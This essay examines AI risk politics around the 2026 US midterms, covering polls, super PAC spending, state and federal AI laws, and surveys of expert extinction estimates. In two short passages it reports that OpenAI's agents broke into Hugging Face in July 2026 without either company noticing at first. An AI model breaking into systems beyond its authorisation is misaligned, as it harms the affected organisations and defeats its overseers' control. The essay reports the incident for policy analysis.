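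People may also notice a warning and draw the wrong lesson from it. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), also by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that a disaster clear enough to alarm everyone would probably come from a fairly weak AI, since a superintelligence would not reveal itself through a clumsy mistake. If a terrorist used AI to build a bioweapon, companies could say that the real danger was misuse and that they needed to build better AI for defence. After COVID-19, governments did not stop research that makes viruses more dangerous, although many scientists thought a laboratory leak was possible. A shock can even speed up a race. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the United States spent much more on science and tried to get ahead.

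A warning helps most when people are ready to learn from it. In 1967 a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 during a ground rehearsal. NASA's engineers understood their spacecraft well enough to trace the probable causes, including damaged wiring and a cabin full of pure oxygen. Six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the Moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with AI companies, which retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare but can't explain what went wrong inside it. Their view may be too bleak, because a company can improve its monitoring and containment without fully understanding the model. But this limited understanding is a good reason to prepare before the next incident.

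Waiting for a warning shot means relying on a test that might miss the danger, and in the worked example that was slightly worse than acting at once. Some politicians responded to the events of 2026. Common Dreams reports that in July the American Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed proposed a new federal agency to oversee AI, but by September he thought this didn't go far enough and backed a pause. That month Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence.

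## Why policymakers act more slowly than the public asks

The politicians who called for a pause or a ban in 2026 went much further than Congress. Polls had shown strong demand for federal action, but at the start of December the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

When Reuters and Ipsos asked Americans in September to choose between two goals, 73% said it was more important for the country to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world, according to The Straits Times. Most also wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards. In an AP-NORC poll, people rated several goals separately. About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly less than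 half said the same about competing with China, the Los Angeles Times reports. Safety ranked higher in both polls, so the forced choice in the first probably doesn't explain its result.

Strong public demand often fails to produce a law, whatever the subject. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) examined 1,779 proposed changes to US policy between 1981 and 2002. Even when about 80% of the public favoured a change, the government adopted it only about 43% of the time. By that standard, Congress's slowness on AI is not unusual, especially since much of the public pressure is recent.

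Legislators have more reason to act if an issue decides votes and voters can tell which party would do something about it. Supporters of action also have to agree on a remedy and overcome any organised opposition. The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 provide evidence on how far AI meets these conditions.

### Whether AI decided votes

Just before the 2026 U.S. midterms, voters cared more about the economy and living costs than about AI. Eighty-four percent of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote (Hartig, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, 2026). In an AP-NORC survey, the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026).

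Exit polls suggest that AI still mattered to many voters. In one, 56% said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That is far more than the 6% of voters who had put AI among their two most important issues in June, but a voter can have any number of major factors. About nine in ten told CBS News (2026) that corruption and the cost of living were major factors. Exit polls can't establish how many people considered AI the most important issue, because it wasn't among the six options in the question about the country's top problem. Of those options, 39% chose the economy and 33% the state of democracy, as reported in Adevărul's *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* (2026).

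The 56% also combines two subjects, AI and data centres. Data centres are buildings full of computers that run AI, and many people object to their noise, electricity use or effect on the environment. A voter could call "AI and data centres" a major factor because of a nearby building site, without worrying about losing control of AI. When the question was about AI data centres alone, more than half of voters still called them a major factor, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). The two subjects overlap, since people who expected AI to do more harm than good also opposed having a data centre in their community.

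AI may have contributed little to Democrats winning both chambers of Congress. In late September, 73% of adults told AP-NORC (2026) that the country was heading in the wrong direction, and 44% of voters in the NBC exit poll said opposing President Trump was one reason for their House vote. Most Republicans didn't want a data centre in their area either, yet Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for their party.

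Politicians may nevertheless act on what they think decided the election. Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas both campaigned against data centres and won. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes Greg Casar, who called the results an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permit rules and protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. The bill deals with the part of AI that voters can see from their homes. Senators could vote for it and tell voters they had listened on AI without doing anything about loss of control.

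### Which party and which remedy

Before the election, voters who wanted action on AI had no obvious party to vote for. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that in a September New York Times/Siena poll, voters trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats to handle AI. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. Trump gave his party no advantage on the issue, since 67% disapproved of how he was handling it. Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better on AI.

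A poll for the campaign group Climate Power suggests a clearer division on AI data centres, with Democrats holding a 21-point advantage on the issue among voters in battleground areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). This doesn't mean that opinion swung by more than 20 points after September, because the group wants stricter energy policy, the poll covered only battlegrounds, and a party can have an advantage on data centres without having one on AI in general.

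A sharper division between the parties would make the choice easier for voters, but it could also make a law harder to pass, because an AI bill that only Democrats support will fail. From January 2027 Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, while Trump remains president. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so Democrats will need up to four Republican votes there. If Trump vetoes a bill, overriding him takes two thirds of each chamber, which is up to 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate than Democrats have.

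The two parties do work together on AI. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It covers only developers of the largest models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. But they have had trouble settling what should happen to state laws. Their June draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

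Lawyers call this preemption, which means a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The July version would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would set only a federal minimum and let stricter state laws stand. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) raises the question of whether the industry would accept this, because companies would still face different rules in different states. A bill therefore loses the support of many safety advocates if it overrides state laws, but companies have less reason to support it if it doesn't.

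Other members of Congress want more drastic measures, including compulsory "kill switches" and a ban on superintelligence. Members also disagree about who should write the rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hakeem Jeffries, the likely new Speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against it to protect their own powers. Members can disagree about both the measures and who writes them without thinking that AI is safe.

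### Campaign money and the power to block

Two networks of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums, fought over AI in the midterms, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. People who make money from AI backed both networks.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
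| Prominent backers | Investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI president Greg Brockman | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores | $8 million against | $15 million for |

Leading the Future has a high success rate partly because it backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that by late October only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance experts told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. A related group then spent more than $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost in South Carolina, which usually votes heavily Republican. Stan (2026) adds in *AI super PACs’ biggest general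 election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. That is hard to reconcile with Leading the Future's 41 wins out of 48, unless one of the counts leaves out safe seats.

Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June. His defeat could deter other legislators from regulating AI, because few would want to face $8 million of hostile advertising. But his supporters spent nearly twice as much as the other side, so money alone can't explain the result. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who also wrote state AI laws, won seats in the House. The Bores race also led OpenAI employees to protest and Brockman to withdraw a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future.

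Donors also do not always get the policies they pay for. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who later endorsed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

Money is more useful for stopping a law than for passing one. Suppose a bill has to get through a committee, the House, the Senate, the president and the courts, with a 70% chance at each stage. If the stages are independent, its chance of passing all five is 0.7⁵, about 17%. Opponents can halve that by halving the bill's chance at just one stage. Leading the Future's spokesman made a similar point after the election, saying that AI regulation could not pass without 60 votes in the Senate.

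The industry can't block all legislation, though, because it wants a federal law too. Without one, states keep passing their own rules. Some companies wanted a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. If they want Congress to override state laws, they will probably have to accept federal safety rules in return.

### Undetected risks and known ones

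Governments can respond late to a danger because nobody has noticed it or because they don't act on warnings. Both happened with products that the American chemist Thomas Midgley helped develop. Scientists didn't recognize that CFCs threatened the ozone layer until the 1970s, after decades of use. Public health experts warned about leaded gasoline in the 1920s, but governments allowed its sale for decades afterward.

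Most of the delay in regulating CFCs came before anyone had detected the danger. Thomas Midgley and his colleagues developed these gases around 1930 for use in refrigerators, where they seemed safer than the poisonous gases then in use. More than 40 years passed before the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the theory, in 1974, that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, while scientists were still arguing about how serious the damage would be. In 1985 British researchers reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol to reduce production.

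Midgley had earlier found that adding lead to petrol made engines run better, and leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. Everyone involved knew that lead was poisonous, and in 1924 five workers died after exposure to the additive at a refinery in New Jersey. Public health experts warned against putting it into the air of every city. The companies said that no one had proved harm to the public at such low doses, and sales continued. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s and banned it for ordinary road vehicles only in 1996.

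AI has involved both a failure to notice danger and a failure to act on it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, neither company noticed at first. By September, however, members of Congress had read about the break-in and heard executives warn of worse, so a lack of information no longer explains why there are no rules on testing and containment. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, described lawmakers as more willing to regulate than before but did not expect a quick result; the House was in recess until November.

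Doctors had established that lead was poisonous, but nobody has established in the same way that AI could cause human extinction. A legislator who doubts that risk is closer to someone judging the ozone theory in 1978, before the ozone hole appeared. The United States did act on that theory, but only against spray cans, which manufacturers could easily replace. The precedent supports cheap precautions against an uncertain danger better than it supports expensive ones.

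### What policymakers think and the reasons they give

Many officials seem to want AI regulation but feel unprepared to write it. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys from 2022 and 2023 in which most local officials supported government oversight. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats, but a majority came to support oversight between the two surveys, after the release of ChatGPT. Many officials also said they knew too little to make decisions about AI. Local officials may think differently from members of Congress, and both surveys took place well before the incidents of 2026.

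Officials can also misjudge what voters want. *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2018) compared American politicians' estimates of opinion in their districts with actual opinion, and found that politicians of both parties thought voters were more conservative than voters actually were. If politicians made the same mistake about AI, they would underestimate support for regulation. However, the study's data are from 2012 and 2014, before AI was much of a political issue.

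The most common public argument against slowing AI development is competition with China, which Trump has used to resist calls for a slowdown. At its strongest, the argument is about safety as well as power. If American companies pause and Chinese ones don't, the United States gives up military and economic advantages and has less influence over what happens next, while the danger remains.

The strength of the argument about competition with China depends on the size of the American lead and the length of the delay. Suppose American companies are 12 months ahead and a testing requirement delays their models by two months. They are still 10 months ahead, and the tests may prevent an accident. If the lead is one month, the same requirement puts them behind. A pause with no end date eventually loses any lead, unless China pauses too. Competition is therefore a good argument against an open-ended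 pause by one country, but a poor one against short safety tests when the lead is comfortable. The public seems to give this argument less weight than the president does, and Republicans give it more than Democrats do.

Some policymakers and companies also worry that regulation would slow economic growth. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions, and even if they are right, the benefit would equal only about 1% of federal revenue over the period.

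CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, makes a better argument, which is that conflicting state laws cause practical problems. Some states, for example, require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. A large company can pay lawyers to sort this out, but a small one may have to leave the state. This is a strong case for a single set of national rules, though a strict federal law would also solve the problem. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah who has proposed his own AI safety bill, objects to blocking the states in the meantime. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said of the proposed override.

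Doubt about speculative harms is harder to answer. A legislator who votes for a safety rule imposes costs that companies can measure to reduce a risk whose probability nobody can calculate. The rule may also target the wrong thing, because a legislature has to define the danger before anyone understands it well, which is an instance of Collingridge's dilemma. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026 with a weaker one that mainly requires giving people notice. Sceptics can take this as a sign that the state acted before it knew what would work.

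But Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had sued over Colorado's law, and the state rewrote it before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The change may therefore reflect the strength of the opposition more than the quality of the original law. Doubt about whether the danger is real is also a weak reason to oppose rules that produce information, such as compulsory incident reports, because these would help legislators find out.

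### A voluntary accord and binding laws

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord needed no vote in Congress, but it is voluntary and a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty. The outside auditor makes it more than a promise to behave well, but it still relies heavily on companies' goodwill, and the Reuters/Ipsos poll had just found that many Americans lacked confidence in the companies' ability to regulate themselves.

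Other governments have passed laws with penalties.

| Law | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | Since August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state | Since January 2026 |
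| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers must publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours | From January 2027 |
| Illinois's law on AI therapy | Nobody may offer therapy by AI in place of a licensed professional | Since August 2025 |

The Illinois law deals with a harm people can already see, while the other three also try to prevent catastrophes. None of the four laws requires a company to get permission before training a more powerful model, so they fall well short of the pause or ban that some campaigners want.

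The EU acted first because its officials started before the public demanded it. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year in which most EU citizens were optimistic about AI. Officials weren't especially quick after that, and the law entered into force more than three years later, in August 2024.

American states have moved faster than Congress partly because they face fewer obstacles. One party often controls both the legislature and the governor's office, and most state senates can pass a bill by simple majority. By CCIA's count, states enacted 131 (about 12%) of the 1,134 AI bills introduced in 2025. In 2026 the governor of Connecticut signed a broad AI law although CCIA had asked him to veto it. California and New York are also more Democratic than the country as a whole, so their voters may want regulation more. But the national polls also found majorities for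 regulation, and Congress didn't pass it.

The federal government has tried to discourage states from regulating AI. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and excluded states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. The privacy group EPIC argues that the president can't cancel state laws this way, since an order isn't a statute. The November elections gave Democrats full control of six more states, and Lau and colleagues expect that states may again move faster than Congress. In Utah, Fiefia withdrew his safety bill earlier in 2026 but plans to reintroduce it next session.

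## Whether the public underrates the risk

Whether Congress is too slow, or the public too calm, depends on how dangerous AI is. Anyone who says that people underrate the risk needs a standard to compare their views against. One is the probability of disaster that experts give. Another is the level of safety that people insist on in other areas, such as air travel. A third is expected loss, which is the probability of a disaster multiplied by the harm it would do. These standards can give different answers, and each has serious faults.

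### Experts and the public compared

The public is more worried than experts about AI in general. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* reports that in 2024 surveys, 51% of American adults and 15% of AI experts were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Job losses greatly worried 56% of the public and 25% of the experts. The groups were closer on inaccurate information from AI, which greatly worried 66% of the public and 70% of the experts.

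This counts against the simple claim that the public is too calm, although the experts could be too calm themselves. About three quarters of the experts expected to benefit personally from AI, compared with a quarter of the public, and people who expect to gain from a technology may more easily accept its effects on others. Like the public, the experts more often worried that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

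Ordinary people also give extinction a higher probability than most experts do. In the Rethink Priorities survey of June 2023, the public's median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 15%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, 1,321 of them gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, as Kestin and Soares report.

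The organisers repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median was 10% and the mean 18%, according to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* on the Czech technology site SMARTmania. The median had doubled from 5%, while the mean had risen by less than two points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump this much when only a few of them change their minds.

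Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* provides newer estimates from a survey conducted in May and June 2026. AI experts estimated the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. They made separate estimates for slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which AI can match or surpass the best humans by 2030.

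| Group | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US adults, June 2023 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 15% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no date given | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 10% |
| AI experts, 2026, slow progress | AI kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026, rapid progress | AI kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 | 10% |

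The experts' estimates all included outcomes broader than extinction, so their estimates for extinction alone should be even lower. By this standard, the typical American overrates the danger. But the public's most common answer was about 1%, so many people gave a lower figure than the typical researcher.

For smaller disasters, the order reverses, and experts see a higher risk than the public does. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62% and the median member of the public at 35%. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, put it at 70%. Experts and superforecasters were most often thinking of cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure.

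The public's two answers are hard to reconcile. If extinction by 2100 has a 15% chance, smaller disasters should be far more likely, yet the public gave an event with 50 deaths only a 35% chance. The answers came from different samples, three years apart, and had different deadlines, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But they do suggest that many people who answer 15% for extinction are expressing unease and haven't compared that figure with anything.

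### What AI researchers worry about most

Surveys that ask AI researchers for probabilities may misrepresent their views. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue that these surveys hide how uncertain and divided researchers are, and treat them as if they could see the future. The team instead asked researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

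In June and July 2024, a survey team emailed 99,516 randomly chosen people who had recently published AI papers. About 7.6% started the survey, and the analysis covers 4,260 people, most of them at universities. The team sorted the 3,718 written answers by hand, assigning each up to three topics. Malicious use was the most common topic, at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% named existential risk, fewer than named hype (5.1%).

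O'Donovan and colleagues go somewhat beyond the data when they conclude that researchers see AI much as Narayanan and Kapoor do, as a normal technology. Another 4% named alignment and control, 2% advanced AI and 1% human disempowerment. Together with existential risk, these topics make up to 10.4% of answers, about the same as malicious use. Someone can consider extinction fairly likely and still be more worried about fraud, which is already happening. The answers also date from two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

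Like Pew's survey, this one found researchers more optimistic than the public. Only 9% of the researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in an earlier survey. But both groups picked the same top three from a list of possible harms: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Researchers differ from the public mainly in expecting more good from AI, rather than in seeing less danger.

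### Why surveys of researchers disagree

Prompting affects researchers' answers as it does everyone else's. In October 2026 Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers whether a self-improving system could pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Nearly two thirds found this very or somewhat plausible, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. In the same survey, almost half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. Headlines reporting only the 3.4% would give readers the opposite impression of the field from headlines reporting only the two thirds.

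Small differences in wording can matter just as much. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that researchers' median date for the "full automation of labor" differed by more than 69 years from their median date for AI that can do most jobs as well as a typical human. If such similar questions lead to such different dates, nobody should put much weight on the difference between a 5% and a 10% chance of extinction.

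Estimates also lose their original time limits as people repeat them. The L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) correctly gives Hubinger's estimate as covering the next ten years, but the summary at the top changes this to extinction "this decade", which has only three or four years left.

About nine in ten researchers did not answer the survey of December 2024, and those who answer may have stronger views than those who don't. O'Donovan and colleagues add that the group behind the survey, AI Impacts, focuses on existential risk. AI Impacts responds in its *FAQ* that critics underestimate the survey because they misunderstand its methods, which it says is partly because it had described them too briefly. A low response rate doesn't show which way a survey is biased, and the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had an equally low one.

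The most alarming estimates come from people who were not randomly sampled. SMARTmania reports that, in filmed interviews with current and former staff of AI companies, Geoffrey Irving put the chance of extinction at about one half and Neel Nanda put it at 10% or more. The organisers acknowledge that they found interviewees through their own contacts and that safety staff are overrepresented. Safety staff were also the most worried group in Field's survey.

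### Whether anyone can check an expert probability

Even if experts agreed, they could all be wrong. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that claims about extinction aren't scientific unless someone can prove or disprove them, according to Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but that nobody knows how to estimate it, International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports.

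Waiting wouldn't help much in choosing between forecasts of extinction. Suppose one expert gives extinction within ten years a 10% chance and another gives it 1%. If humanity survives the ten years, the first expert will have given that outcome a 90% chance and the second 99%, which favors the second forecast by a factor of only 0.99/0.90, or 1.1.

Forecasts of smaller disasters are easier to check, because they should start to come true or fail within years. That is a reason to take the gap between 62% and 35% more seriously than the gap in extinction estimates. But someone who predicts cyberattacks well may still have no special insight into human extinction.

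### Safety levels that people accept elsewhere

Surveys can also ask how much risk people are willing to tolerate, rather than how likely a disaster is. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports a survey of 933 Australians, of whom 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Flying carries a risk of death of about 1 in 30 million per flight, and about 150 people a year die. Noetel writes that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier according to expert forecasters, equivalent to five Dreamliners crashing every day, and 30,000 times riskier according to AI experts.

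The article doesn't show how Noetel arrived at 4,000, but its other numbers allow a reconstruction. Multiplying 150 deaths by 4,000 gives 600,000 a year, roughly the number of people aboard five full Dreamliners a day. The factor therefore seems to be the ratio of *expected* yearly deaths from AI to yearly deaths in aviation. Over the 75 years to 2100, the expected deaths from AI would total 45 million. At Noetel's lowest estimate, a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2100, the average catastrophe would have to kill over two billion people to produce that total.

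An average that high makes sense if some of the catastrophes are extinctions. Noetel's higher forecast for a catastrophe is 12%, and in a well-known forecasting tournament the estimate for extinction from AI this century was about 3%. If the other 9% are catastrophes that kill a tenth of the world's eight billion people, the expected number of deaths is

(0.03 × 8 billion + 0.09 × 0.8 billion) / 75 ≈ 4.2 million a year

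This is about 28,000 times the number of aviation deaths, close to Noetel's 30,000. The same method gives a factor of 4,000 for the lower forecast if extinction accounts for 0.4 of its 2 percentage points. In both cases more than two thirds of the expected deaths come from extinction, so the factor depends mostly on the estimates that are hardest to check.

The Dreamliner image is misleading for the same reason. Five crashes a day would be certain and visible, whereas with a 2% chance of catastrophe, there would most likely be no catastrophe. The factor of 4,000 also depends on the unit. A death toll of 600,000 a year would mean an annual risk of about 1 in 13,000 for each person alive. Someone who takes ten flights a year accepts a risk of about 1 in 3 million, so for that person AI would be about 225 times as dangerous as flying.

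A bigger problem is the choice of aviation as the standard for AI. Nobody has shown that it is a better comparison than road travel, which people accept even though crashes kill more than a million people a year worldwide. An expected 600,000 deaths would be unacceptable by the standard of aviation but tolerable by that of roads. Starr had inferred acceptable risk from what people already put up with, but that differs enormously from one activity to another.

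It is also easy to tell a pollster that AI should be as safe as flying, even without thinking that AI is very dangerous. In October 2025 Roy Morgan found that only 25% of Australians saw a risk of extinction from AI in the next 20 years, up from 20% in 2023. *Australians are concerned about AI risks*, which covers an earlier wave of the survey that Noetel reports, found more worry, with about a third of respondents thinking extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years. Unlike Americans and Britons, they ranked AI as a more likely cause of extinction than a pandemic.

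Noetel's survey provides better evidence in its questions about trade-offs. Half of the respondents wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Eighty percent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. If the forecasters' lowest estimate of 2% is right, the risk is already higher than half of Australians would accept, even for a very large benefit. This argument doesn't depend on the comparison with aviation, but it still depends on the forecast, and the respondents didn't actually have to give anything up.

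### Expected loss

Risk managers usually combine probability and harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites the international standard ISO 31000, which advises organisations to rank risks by likelihood and impact and to spend effort in proportion to expected harm. On this view, the public underrates AI risk if AI's share of public concern is smaller than its share of the expected harm.

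The calculation needs probabilities from experts, so it has the same problems as other expert estimates. In late 2025 Saeri and colleagues had 272 experts rate 24 risks from AI over three rounds, between which they could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. On average the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, unless companies and governments took further precautions. If these 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, at least one such catastrophe would be about 85% likely. The risks overlap a good deal, so the true figure should be lower. But experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave at most a one-in-four chance by 2031 to any AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, even though 50 deaths is far fewer than Saeri and colleagues' threshold for a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues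 describe their numbers as beliefs, not calibrated frequencies.

The harm is no easier to quantify. In their study, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage, or something intangible such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. If a government values each life at $10 million, a million deaths are a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the $100 billion threshold. A 10% chance of "catastrophe" could then mean an expected loss of $10 billion or $1 trillion. The range is wider still for extinction, because people disagree about whether to count only those alive today or also everyone who would have lived later. That choice also affects how low Price's bar for concern should be.

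Where people should direct their effort also depends on how much it would reduce each risk, not just on the size of the expected loss. Suppose the expected loss is 100 from AI and 20 from pandemics, and the same money could remove either 1% of the AI loss or half of the pandemic loss. Spending it on AI would prevent a loss of 1, while spending it on pandemics would prevent a loss of 10. A voter could therefore consider AI the greatest danger and still reasonably want the government to deal with pandemics first.

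This standard is still the most useful of the three for comparing AI with other dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely it was that any cause would kill more than 10% of humanity, and calculated how much of that risk each expert attributed to AI. The median share was about 67% if AI progress is rapid and 30% if it is slow. In the rapid case, these experts think AI is more dangerous than nuclear war, pandemics and everything else together, so a public that ranks it below each of them has the order wrong. The public could be right if progress is slow. Some of the disagreement may be about labels, because experts who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming part of every route to catastrophe. A Briton who writes "pandemic" might be thinking of the same engineered virus that an expert counts under AI.

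People can also underrate a risk by the standard of their own beliefs. A 15% chance of extinction by 2100 is about 1 in 500 a year, more than 15 times an average American's risk of dying on the roads. Most people in that survey hardly worried about AI, so they were much too calm if they meant the 15%. Newer polls leave the same doubt about whether people mean their answers. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* reports that in September 2026 an average of 12% across six Western countries agreed that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, but it is hard to believe that one person in eight lives as if that were true.

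### Opinions before and after a talk at Harvard

If people underrate the risk because they have never thought it through, hearing the argument should raise their estimates. Kestin and Soares tested something close to this on 11 March 2026, at a public event at Harvard about the book Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, and Kestin then put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes. Before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Of about 180 attendees, 89 gave before-and-after answers that the researchers could match.

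The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, which makes the change look larger than it was. People could choose only among seven bands, so a small shift in answers could move the median a whole band. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. Of the others, 29 raised their answer and 6 lowered it.

These people were also not representative of the general public. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and before anyone spoke, their mean estimate was about three times that of AI researchers in 2023. The people who didn't answer the second survey may have been less convinced than those who did. There was no comparison group, and although the survey was anonymous, some respondents may have felt they were expected to give a higher number.

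Most of the change in estimates came from newcomers. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the 10 self-described experts, none raised it and 2 lowered it. Before the talk, people who knew the arguments well had given about the same estimates as people who didn't, so familiarity alone hadn't made this audience more worried. The newcomers may have learned of a danger they had overlooked, or they may have been responding to a skilled speaker making a case they hadn't heard before.
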